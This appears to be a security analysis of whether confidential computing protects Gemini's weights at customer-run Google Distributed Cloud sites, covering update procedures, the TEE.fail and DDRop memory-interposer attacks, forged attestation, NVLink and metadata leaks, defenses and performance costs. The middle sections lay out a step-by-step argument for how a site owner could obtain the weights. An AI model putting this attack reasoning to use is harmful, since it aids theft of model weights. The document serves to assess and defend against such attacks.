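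The procedure for the portable appliance is stricter and better documented. According to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*, staff download a package signed by Google, check the signature, copy the package to a USB drive, and check the signature again inside the air-gapped environment. One command then upgrades the software and firmware, including the operating systems, the network switch and the storage. Google issues patches monthly and expects customers to install them monthly, or sooner if it sends a warning.

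A valid signature shows that a package came from Google, but not that it is the latest version, so an old package with a known flaw would still pass the signature check. To protect the weights, the system would also have to refuse older versions, or Google would have to remove their measurements from the approved list.

If Gemini runs in a CVM at these sites, updates must also include a new list of approved measurements. Google could sign the list and send it on the same drive, so that nobody on site has to decide which versions to trust. Patches to the processor's firmware can take more work. Where Intel requires a new registration, staff must carry the patch in, the new platform manifest out and the new certificate back in. Each of these three crossings of the air gap may need a security officer's approval. Operators will be tempted to postpone such patches, even though some fix flaws in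 confidential computing itself.

Google has not documented how the weights of a new Gemini model reach an air-gapped site. They probably travel as encrypted files on portable storage, like the rest of the software, although Cirrascale has described replacing the whole server. If staff carry the weights in on a drive, encrypting them matters as much as protecting the GPUs, because a courier or customs officer could copy the drive. The key should travel separately, or already be in a key store that the courier cannot reach.

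## Testing the protection against an owner with physical access

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD do not promise that confidential computing will withstand someone who attaches equipment to the server. The customer for Gemini on GDC connected owns the server and can open it. In October 2025, researchers forged the Intel reports that attestation depends on, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. In September 2026, another team forged reports with $159 worth of parts. Nobody has publicly reported stealing Gemini's weights this way, and whether some steps of the attack would work depends on checks that Google has not described. But unless Google has added protections it has not published, it should assume that a capable and determined owner could steal the weights.

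### What the manufacturers exclude

NVIDIA states in its threat model that people with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data center staff, shouldn't be able to see the weights or their keys "through normal platform control". Attaching a device to the memory is not normal control, and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels. The design is meant to protect the weights from a customer who wants them, but not from one who opens the machine to get them. NVIDIA also excludes attacks by a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, who would not need to touch the hardware.

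Intel (2026) is more precise about what its processors can do, and rates two modes of TDX in a technical paper on memory protection. The default mode is logical integrity. The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a short check value with each piece of data so the processor can detect changes. "Replay" in the table means feeding old data back to the processor as if it were current.

| Protection against | Software attack, either mode | Physical attack, default mode | Physical attack, stricter mode |
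|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Changing memory | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replay | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" protection against reading means protection from an attacker who sees the encrypted data only once, for example by removing the memory after switching the machine off, but not from one who watches the data change while the machine runs. Intel first issued this paper in November 2025, a month after it responded to the TEE.fail attack. In an earlier white paper on TDX, Intel had claimed protection from "many hardware-based attacks" and said that customers could avoid having to trust the cloud's operators. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the earlier one could easily have expected more protection.

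AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP, its technology for CVMs. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Google's certified machine has Intel processors, so AMD's position matters mainly for systems like the one NVIDIA used to test its reference design.

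NVIDIA aimed to protect against more physical attacks in 2023 than in 2026. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) listed resistance to "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's three main goals, giving the example that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". An interposer is a small device that sits between two parts of a computer and observes or changes the signals between them, and DDR is the type of memory that the main processor uses. Nertney excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks and attempts to stop the service. The 2026 threat model excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones.

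Nertney was describing an early release and warned that it might not support every claim in his paper. NVIDIA could encrypt everything that enters or leaves its GPU, but Nertney left it to Intel and AMD to meet NVIDIA's goal of protecting the main processor's DDR memory, and neither company promises that protection.

Critics consider these exclusions unreasonable. According to the press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, none of the three companies states its exclusions prominently, and all three recommend the technology for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a major threat. The article quotes Moore, a security specialist with over thirty years' experience, as saying that protection from physical access was "the entire point". Bruce Schneier, another security specialist, agreed that this is "exactly the threat model" the technology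 should address (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

The critics' objection applies fully to GDC connected, because Google is withholding the weights from the same organization that guards the building. The manufacturers have a reasonable case in a public cloud, where the cloud company guards its own buildings, would lose its business if customers caught it stealing data, and mostly needs protection against hackers and individual employees.

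### How TEE.fail defeats Intel's attestation

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, examines how much a physical attack on a modern server costs and whether a hobbyist could carry one out. Earlier research had estimated the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The team built an interposer and observed the memory traffic for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. They were the first to do this with DDR5, the memory in current servers.

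The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but the owner of an ordinary server normally has them. According to Schneier on Security, the attack takes three minutes.

The attack works because Intel's memory encryption is deterministic. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, and "yes" appears on the wires as 7F and "no" as C2. An observer who sees 7F, 7F, C2 knows that the first two answers were the same and the third was different. If the observer can work out what one of them meant, they can work out the others without the encryption key.

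Encryption that mixes in a new value at every write would prevent this, because "yes" would look different each time. Intel used such a method in an earlier version of SGX for personal computers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. On the link to NVIDIA's GPUs, the encryption does change with every message. Nertney called it "unacceptable" for repeated data to produce repeated encrypted messages there. The weights therefore have stronger encryption on their way to the GPU than in the memory they come from.

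The weights themselves are still hard to read when the encryption is deterministic. Intel encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If each weight takes up two bytes, a block holds eight of them, with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, too many for an observer to compile into a dictionary. The attack suits short secrets that a program uses in a predictable way, such as cryptographic keys, so a thief would go after a key that unlocks the weights.

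Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server that had Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate". This key certifies the key that signs attestation reports, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. With the extracted key, they could sign a report with any measurement they chose, for software that had no hardware protection.

In the hospital example, the software firm checks that a genuine chip signed the report. A report forged this way would pass because its signature traces back to a genuine Intel processor. It would also contain the correct random number, since the attacker can insert the latest one. The firm would then encrypt its file key with a public key the attacker had chosen.

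The researchers also got past the GPU check. They tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX, and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The attack did not require breaking a GPU or copying its identity key, because the GPU's report was genuine and the forged Intel report hid the fact that it came from another computer.

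Securing attestation alone would not stop the attack. In a separate test on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its transactions private, the team read a participant's private key directly from protected memory. This gave them the master key for the whole network without forging a report. They also extracted signing keys from a CVM on AMD's newest processors.

Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. Intel did not dispute the result, but wrote that the research did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

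### A cheaper attack in 2026

TEE.fail only reads memory. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack that also makes the processor read outdated data as current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing protection against replay. Suppose trusted firmware overwrites "open" with "closed" in a protected memory location. If the attacker stops "closed" from arriving, the processor will still read "open". The old data decrypts correctly, so the encryption does not expose the lost write.

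An older attack, Battering RAM, also interfered with memory, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected systems with DDR4, the previous type of memory. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of this active kind on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The parts cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, excluding labor and development. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. As with TEE.fail, the attacker must already control the host software.

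Two of the team's results on TDX are especially relevant to model weights:

- In the default mode, they copied the readable memory of a running CVM that belonged to someone else. They then restored the original data, so the CVM continued to work and its attestation status did not change.
- In both modes, they started a CVM of their own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement.

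In the second result, the attacker doesn't need to steal Intel's key, because the genuine processor signs the false attestation. The stricter TDX mode prevents the first result but not the second.

The Hacker News wrote that the team was releasing its designs and code. Security researchers can use these to check their own defenses, but attackers will also need less skill. One of the researchers, Daniel Moghimi, works at Google, so the company has had in-house expertise on this attack. A buyer can't conclude from this that Google has changed anything in GDC because of the attack.

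### From a forged report to readable weights

The machine that Google documents for GDC connected uses DDR5 memory and Intel TDX. Its processors are almost certainly from a generation on Intel's list, since those are the ones that combine the two. Choosing Blackwell GPUs instead of Hopper would not remove the weakness, because it is in the main processor's memory. A newer server may not avoid it either, since Intel's list includes Xeon 6.

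The table lists the steps in the argument that an owner could use a forged report to obtain Gemini's weights. "Shown" means researchers have demonstrated the step on comparable hardware, but none of them tested Google's product.

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can open the server and work on it without Google present | Documented | The customer houses and maintains the machine |
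| The owner can control the host software for long enough | Inferred | Google manages this software, but only after its technician has installed it |
| An attacker can extract Intel's key or make the processor sign a false measurement | Shown | TEE.fail and DDRop |
| The resulting report can carry the measurement of a trusted program | Shown | TEE.fail and DDRop |
| Google's attestation service accepts the report | Inferred | Google has not published what else it checks |
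| Google either doesn't check the GPU or accepts a report from another computer's GPU | Shown for dstack, inferred for Gemini | TEE.fail |
| Google then releases the key to the weights | Inferred | NVIDIA's general design |
| The owner has the encrypted weights or can download them | Inferred | The download crosses the customer's network, and the customer owns the drives |

If every premise holds, the owner can decrypt the weights on an unprotected machine and copy them. The research supports the technically difficult premises. The others depend on how Google built its service, and Google could make at least two of them false.

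One is control of the host software. Google's management of the host is a real obstacle on a running machine, because both attacks need control beneath the CVM. But the customer has full control of the server before Google's technician arrives. Intel's key belongs to the processor, so a key extracted then would still work after Google's software was installed. Google could prevent this by resetting the processors' keys during installation and registering them with Intel again, but it has not said whether its technician does so.

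The other is Google's acceptance of the report. If Google's check of the host environment requires a report from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a thief would also have to get past a second chip that has its own key, and Intel's key would not help with that. A check that tied the GPUs to this server would block the attack that worked on dstack. Google has not documented either check.

An owner might also attack a genuine Gemini CVM after it has decrypted the weights in its memory, without interfering with Google's checks. DDRop copied CVM memory in TDX's default mode, and TEE.fail read a short key from protected memory. Every report would be truthful in such an attack, so better verification of the CVM would not help. The owner would need to control the host software while Gemini was running, so Google's management of the host and its checks on the host matter more. The TDX mode matters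 too, and Google hasn't said which one it uses.

The few hundred dollars of parts would deter almost nobody, since even a Flash model would be worth far more. The main deterrents are the need for skilled labor and the risk of discovery. A bank or hospital probably has neither the skills nor a good reason to try, but an intelligence agency or a company that develops competing models might have both.

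At an air-gapped site, Google's operators make the host harder for the owner to control, but the owner has more time and any verifier is in the same building. TEE.fail also weakens one possible defense, a key store that runs inside SGX, as Fortanix's does, because Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from that kind of protected memory. An HSM would be a better place for the key, but once the key reaches a CVM with deterministic memory encryption, it is exposed to the same weakness.

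### What the replies would stop

Google and the manufacturers could respond to this argument in several ways. The table compares how each response would affect three forms of attack. The entries are inferred from how the published attacks work.

| Reply | Forged report with a key from some other machine | False report from the customer's own machine | Copying the memory of a genuine Gemini CVM |
|---|---|---|---|
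| Registering individual machines | Stops it | Does not stop it, but points to a suspect | No effect |
| Tamper evidence | No effect | May reveal it | May reveal it |
| Contracts | Deter customers | Deter customers | Deter customers |
| Choosing trusted customers | Limits who can try | Limits who can try | Limits who can try |
| Securing the building | No effect | Stops outsiders, not the owner | Stops outsiders, not the owner |

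Chuang and colleagues recommend releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places. Google could do something similar by registering each processor's identity along with the server details it already collects. A thief who bought a used server and extracted its key could then not use that key to pose as a Gemini customer. If an attacker used a registered machine's key, Google would know whose machine it was.

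This recommendation doesn't protect against a customer who wants to steal the weights, because the registered processor is in the customer's building, where the customer can attack it. The recommendation assumes that somebody trustworthy controls the place where the machine is kept. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related defense, in which an organization endorses the machines. The endorsement is only as reliable as the organization's physical control of the machines, and on GDC connected the customer has that control.

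Ordinary attestation does not establish where a machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a flaw in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. An attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Google has not published which protocol its key release uses, so it is unclear whether the flaw affects Gemini.

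**Tamper evidence.** A seal or sensor on the lid could show that someone had opened the server. The certified machine comes with a factory record of its parts, but checking against it might not reveal an interposer, because the processor and memory modules would still be the original ones. A check of the memory's speed could have revealed the earlier DDR5 equipment, which had to slow the memory down, but De Meulemeester and colleagues designed DDRop to run at full speed.

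Evidence of tampering also helps only if someone acts on it before the weights are stolen. Dell's technicians may open the machine for legitimate repairs, which gives an owner an innocent explanation for a broken seal. To make seals useful, Google would have to stop the model whenever anyone opened the case, then inspect the machine before releasing the key again. Google's customer documentation does not describe such an inspection. Driggers of Cirrascale said its machines shut down when they detect tampering, but he did not say whether they would detect a device attached to the memory.

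**Contracts.** As with GDC air-gapped, a contract should deter most companies from copying the weights but does little to stop a state from copying them in secret. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way an attacker might reach the hardware. The customer might be unable to refuse such a demand or tell Google about it.

**Trusted customers.** Customers have to order the connected product through a Google representative, so Google can turn away buyers it does not trust. This probably protects the weights more than any seal does, since most organizations tempted to steal them would also be likely to attract scrutiny. But a trusted customer may still have untrustworthy people with access to its server room. The DDRop attack needs only one short visit, and the DDRop paper lists technicians, contractors and people who handle the server in transit as possible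 attackers. An insider who is not a system administrator would also need an accomplice or stolen credentials to control the host.

Every site running the same model holds the same weights, so a thief needs to succeed at only one. The weights are therefore only as well protected as they are at the least careful customer's site, and the risk of theft grows with the number of sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 1 percent with 10 sites and about 9.5 percent with 100.

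The manufacturers' own answer to physical attacks is to **secure the building**, which works well for many systems. *TEE Anchor* points out that attackers find it harder to install an interposer in a tightly guarded data center. Google's buildings fit that description, and those of a partner such as Cirrascale might too. But at a customer's own site, the guards work for the owner, so they can't be relied on to stop the owner from installing one.

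Together, these measures would stop most thieves other than the owner and discourage most owners. None of them makes the hardware secure against an owner who has decided to steal the weights and can find the right specialists.

### Prospects for a fix

Intel cannot fix deterministic encryption with an update. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, updating the microcode (a processor's internal instructions) cannot change the memory encryption on current processors. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Anyone who buys a server with today's processors can therefore expect it to have this weakness for as long as it is in use.

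Intel offers software developers a partial remedy. A program can add random data to a secret and change that data at every write, so that the encrypted bytes no longer repeat. Google could protect the key to the weights this way while the key is in the CVM's memory, though this would take some extra storage. However, Google can't rewrite the Intel program whose key TEE.fail extracts. Random data also wouldn't restore protection against replay, so it wouldn't stop DDRop.

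Google could also turn on the stricter TDX mode, if the certified machine supports it. This would block DDRop's copying of another CVM's memory, but it would not prevent the false measurements or stop TEE.fail from reading keys. It would also reduce reliability on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, because Intel stores the check values in space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors.

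Intel plans to drop SGX in favor of TDX in later processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX currently protects the program that signs TDX's reports, so Intel will have to protect the signing key in some other way. If the new program also keeps its secrets in memory with deterministic encryption, an interposer could threaten it too. A buyer considering a future GDC server should ask Google whether the processor encrypts memory differently on every write and whether it detects old data. For the current server, the most useful questions are which TDX mode Google uses, whether it resets the processors' keys at installation, and what its attestation service checks besides Intel's signature.

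## Checking known flaws and performance costs of confidential GPUs

Three independent studies found weaknesses in what confidential GPUs hide and in what their users can verify, but none extracted model weights. The protection slows a well-tuned Blackwell server by a few percent, but software not adapted to it can lose more than a third of its speed. All the tests covered components like those in GDC, not the Gemini product, and we found no public test of the product itself. Google has not documented which of Hopper's protection modes the H200 machine uses.

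### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

GPUs that share a large model exchange intermediate results over NVLink, through switching chips called NVSwitches. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Hopper and Blackwell protect this traffic. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, Protected PCIe, encrypts data between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. It relies on assigning all eight GPUs to one CVM, so that no other customer's virtual machine shares the connections. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic.

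Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, compare these two modes with the simpler one in which a CVM has a single GPU.

| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | NVLink traffic | Use of the server's other GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | One | None | Other CVMs can use them |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | All eight | Unencrypted, private to one CVM | None left over |
| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Two, four or eight | Encrypted | Other CVMs can use them |

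Keeping NVLink private protects its traffic from other tenants but not from someone who opens the server. A reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic, and calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply lists three obstacles to such an attack: equipment that can decode NVLink is probably hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might slow or corrupt the data enough for the user to notice. The last obstacle offers Google little protection on GDC connected, because the user could be the attacker.

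The traffic would mostly expose the customer's data rather than the weights, but the intermediate results might help a thief reconstruct the weights. Someone who sees that a single weight turned 4 into 2 can work out that the weight is 0.5. In a real model, each result combines thousands of weights and passes through further steps, so reconstructing the weights would be far harder, and none of the studies tried it.

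Google Cloud does not say which mode it uses on the H200 machine. It refers to several CVMs, which suggests the single-GPU mode, because in Protected PCIe only one CVM could have GPUs. The plural could also just be a general way of describing the product. In single-GPU mode, no data would cross NVLink and the gap would disappear, but Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to fit into one GPU's 141 gigabytes of memory. Google has not published the model's size.

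A buyer can reasonably ask for written confirmation of the GPUs' confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* requires each deployment of NVIDIA's own reference design to document that mode, along with the firmware and the acceptance tests.

NVLink encryption on Blackwell GPUs also depends on the driver. In the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a CVM with eight GPUs. A reply said that B200 support would come in a later release, and the user afterwards confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. A buyer of a Blackwell system should therefore ask for the driver version as well as the GPU model.

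### Readable metadata on the H100

Gu and colleagues also looked for data that leaves the protected areas in readable form. They decoded 1,588 types of command and examined the shared memory from the host, as a dishonest administrator could. They found six paths between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue information, which an attacker could alter to repeat, reorder or skip commands |
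| Small memory transfers through that processor | The time taken, which hints at the size |
| Reports of GPU memory errors | That a new error has occurred |
| Automatic movement of data between processor and GPU memory | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets it up |
| Wiping of freed GPU memory | The wiping commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA, which loads the weights and runs the model | Unknown, because the software is closed |

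In the first path, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the queue's labels readable in shared memory. An attacker can easily find them among many gigabytes because the table of addresses that points to the queue starts with its own address. The attacker checks the start of each memory page until one contains that page's own address, then follows the table to the labels. For some commands, the attacker can guess the type with high accuracy from the labels alone.

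On the five paths the researchers could inspect, only context about the computation was at risk, not the weights. In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the technology "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Context can give a thief some help in learning a model's architecture. Earlier researchers reconstructed models by watching unencrypted connections inside a computer, but encryption now makes this harder.

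The wiping of GPU memory matters more to a model owner. An attacker cannot change the wiping commands, because the GPU checks their signatures, but could tamper with the signal that wiping has finished. The driver might then treat memory that still holds weights as empty. This alone would not expose the weights, because the barrier around GPU memory would still block the host.

The last row of the table matters most for Gemini because the weights take that path. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too. The team used drivers from versions 550 and 570, so later versions may behave differently.

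### Attestation on Google's public cloud

The study closest to Google's own technology is CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested CVMs with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs that Google Cloud was offering for early access. These machines were in Google's data centers and under its physical control, unlike GDC connected machines.

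CENSUS built a small server inside the CVM and put the fingerprint of the server's connection certificate into the Intel report. A client could then check that it was talking to the machine that produced the report, and request the GPU's attestation over the same connection. CENSUS also tried to rebuild parts of the trusted software from source code and compare their fingerprints with those in the reports.

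Attestation of both the processor and the GPU worked largely as intended. Intel's service for checking the two together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS had to link the checks itself. It also identified four weaknesses in the chain of trust:

- **CVM firmware.** Google provides a tool for checking the measurement of the firmware that starts the CVM, but does not publish the source code. Outsiders can confirm that it is Google's firmware without knowing everything it does.
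- **TDX module.** CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports and got a matching fingerprint. It could not do the same for the module that isolates the CVMs, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it.
- **Intel's signing power.** Intel can derive the key that certifies a processor's reports, so it could sign a false report that passes every signature check. CENSUS considers this unlikely.
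- **GPU driver.** The GPU's report covers the firmware running on the GPU, but not the driver in the CVM that sets up the encryption. A malicious driver could undermine the protection.

These weaknesses affect Google and its customers differently. Google knows what its own firmware does, so the closed source code is a problem for customers who want to verify what happens to their prompts. Both Google and its customers have to trust Intel's module. Intel's signing power and the driver could put the weights at risk, because a false report or a malicious driver could lead Google to release the key to an unsafe machine. CENSUS did not carry out either attack.

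Google can fix the driver gap by including the driver in the CVM's measured software, as NVIDIA's general design does. It has no equivalent fix for Intel's signing power, but a second, independent check of the machine would help with both that and the physical attack in TEE.fail.

### Control of the switches on the B300

Yin and Wang, of Phala Network, tested a server with eight B300 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran two confidential virtual machines (CVMs) at the same time, each with two GPUs. Only the GPUs assigned to a CVM were visible inside it, so the separation between tenants worked in the cases they tested. Data moved between the two GPUs in a CVM at 510 gigabytes per second.

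A program on the host called Fabric Manager groups the GPUs and sets the routing tables that direct traffic through the NVSwitches. From inside its CVM, a tenant can check the Intel evidence, the GPUs' reports and whether the NVLink connections are healthy, but it cannot verify Fabric Manager, its settings or the routing tables. Someone who controlled the host could therefore misroute NVLink traffic, and attestation might not show it.

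Yin and Wang found this gap by examining what evidence the tenant receives, and did not try to exploit it. Blackwell's encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so the likely harms are leaked information about traffic patterns and less reliable service. The weights would be at risk only if they crossed NVLink and the encryption also failed.

Blackwell gives the tenant less control over the NVSwitches than Hopper does. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA assigns the four NVSwitches to the same virtual machine as the GPUs, and it says attestation measures the switches too. Blackwell encrypts the traffic but leaves the switches under the host's control. On GDC connected, Google manages the host software, so it would probably run Fabric Manager. This difference therefore matters most if a customer takes over the host.

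The tests also did not fully cover running a large model. Yin and Wang started CVMs with four GPUs but did not run calculations on them, and a software fault prevented them from testing a full workload on eight GPUs.

### Measured losses of speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* is the source of the claim that protected GPUs reach up to 98 percent of unprotected speed. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on a B300 server with 4 to 256 requests at once. Only two of the 14 combinations of load and input length reached 98 percent or better. The average was about 96 percent and the worst was 92.5 percent. NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline without an optional setting for communication between GPUs, so the gap might have been larger against a server tuned purely for speed.

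In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server with eight B200s. They did not examine whether the protection was secure. They work for Confidential.ai and, like NVIDIA and Phala Network, presumably have an interest in the technology's success. The table shows how much protection reduced the text each system produced per second.

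| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200 | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
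| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests, unadapted software | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-31B, 128 requests at once | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% |
| Yin and Wang | One H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | About 11% |

The B300 figures from Yin and Wang come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Their H200 test is the closest to Google's certified machine, but it used one GPU and a different model. GPT-OSS-120B lost little performance partly because the load was light, and a server with spare time can absorb delays.

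Much of the range comes from software. After Asad and Grunseid adapted the serving software, a larger model on one B200 lost less than 1 percent of its performance in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst. Google supplies the software that runs Gemini at GDC sites, so the customer probably cannot make such changes and depends on Google to have made them.

When several GPUs share a model, the slowdown from encryption also depends on the length of the answer. The model first processes the whole input, during which the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data over NVLink. It then produces the answer one token at a time, with much less traffic at each step. A longer answer therefore spreads the initial delay over more tokens.

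This could affect retrieval-augmented generation, which Google recommends for GDC and which often combines long documents with a short answer. In one test with 256-token answers, Asad and Grunseid increased the input from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the performance loss rose from 9.0 to 14.5 percent. With another model, divided among the GPUs in a way that needs less communication, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range. The loss for a Gemini customer therefore depends on how Google divides the model, which it has not published.

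NVLink encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between B200s by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for small transfers from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations in which all the GPUs combine or exchange results, Asad and Grunseid state a loss of 10 percent, but the speeds they report imply 13 to 16 percent. Training slows more than answering questions does, because it requires the GPUs to communicate constantly. It slowed by 11 to 13 percent in two tests and by 24 percent in a third.

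### Why transfers suffer most

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied large tables of numbers at 99.8 percent of its unprotected rate. It can do this because the barrier around GPU memory does not require encrypting every byte inside it. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but the other two research teams describe them as readable. Reading the weights directly from this memory would require opening the GPU's package, which would probably destroy the GPU.

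Encryption makes transfers between the CVM and the GPU much slower. It cut the rate on the H200 from 55 to 10 gigabytes per second, and the B300 reached only 11 with encryption. Programs normally hide transfer time by copying data while the GPU calculates, but protection makes many copies wait for one another. Changing one scheduling setting so that the software no longer tried to overlap this work raised the output of a protected B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

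Many small crossings between the processor and the GPU cause more delay than a few large ones because each adds a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid found that protection added about 12 microseconds each time the processor sent the GPU an instruction. A model that needed about 185 instructions for each step of its answer took roughly 2.2 milliseconds longer per step, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for the whole step without protection.

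Yin and Wang disagree with Asad and Grunseid about the main cause. In Yin and Wang's B300 tests, the delay in sending instructions did not explain the loss, and 1,138 small copies accounted for nearly all of it. NVIDIA agrees with Asad and Grunseid that this delay is often the larger factor. The tests used different software and GPUs, so each explanation may be right for the system tested. In either case, the remedy is to bundle the work into fewer crossings.

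The worst case in Yin and Wang's tests was reloading a model's KV cache (its stored calculations for an earlier text) from CPU memory. The wait for the first token of the answer rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Operators can avoid this by keeping the cache on the GPU, if it has enough memory.

The relative loss can be larger on faster GPUs. If protection adds 3 milliseconds to a 30-millisecond step, the step takes 10 percent longer. On a GPU that needs only 12 milliseconds, the same delay adds 25 percent. In one comparison, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26 percent on the B300. A customer who moves from H200 to Blackwell should still get more output, but may lose a larger share of it to protection.

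Loading the weights also requires a large transfer, which affects how long Gemini takes to return after a missed heartbeat. With protection on, Yin and Wang loaded a model of about 63 gigabytes in 287 seconds with standard software and 8.4 seconds with software they had adapted. At the rate they measured on the H200, filling one GPU's memory would take at least 14 seconds. Loading alone should therefore take seconds or minutes, unless the machine has to download the model again.

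### Extra capacity for a site

If each server loses 20 percent of its output, the same workload needs 25 percent more servers, because the extra servers lose output too. The total number needed is the number needed without protection divided by one minus the fraction of output lost.

Suppose a hospital group needs 19,000 tokens per second at peak and an unprotected server produces 5,000. Both numbers are invented, but the losses come from the tests above.

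| Loss | Tokens per second per server | Servers by calculation | Servers to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 3% (long answers, adapted software) | 4,850 | 3.92 | 4 |
| 11% (one H200) | 4,450 | 4.27 | 5 |
| 14.4% (short answers) | 4,280 | 4.44 | 5 |
| 39% (unadapted software) | 3,050 | 6.23 | 7 |

A 3 percent loss costs this group nothing because its four servers had some spare capacity, but at 11 percent it has to buy a fifth server with eight GPUs. Each GDC connected deployment is one complete server, so a small difference in the loss can change the price a lot.

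The customer cannot measure the performance loss on its own machine, because Gemini on GDC connected runs only in CVMs and there is no unprotected version to compare. It can still plan capacity by asking Google for a trial with its own documents, typical answer lengths and busiest load, and measuring how many tokens per second the protected server delivers.

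## Judging the offer against security standards and outside criticism

Google is probably following its own safety framework when it ships Gemini to customers' sites, because the framework requires strong protection only for models more dangerous than most of those on GDC. The product would not meet RAND's conditions for protecting the most dangerous models, mainly because today's processors do not resist physical attacks. The protection looks good against hackers and ordinary administrators but poor against a state that owns the site.

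### What analysts and critics said

The analysts who commented in April 2025 focused mostly on the market. In TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner said many of his clients were using or testing open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. He did not object to those models, but said companies working on their own premises had no way to get a frontier model with enterprise-grade safety features and liability protection.

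Devin Dickerson of Forrester, another research firm, linked the announcement to competition from Broadcom, which was promoting its VMware software as a cheaper alternative to public clouds. He also said connecting AI to a company's existing data matters far more than the choice of model.

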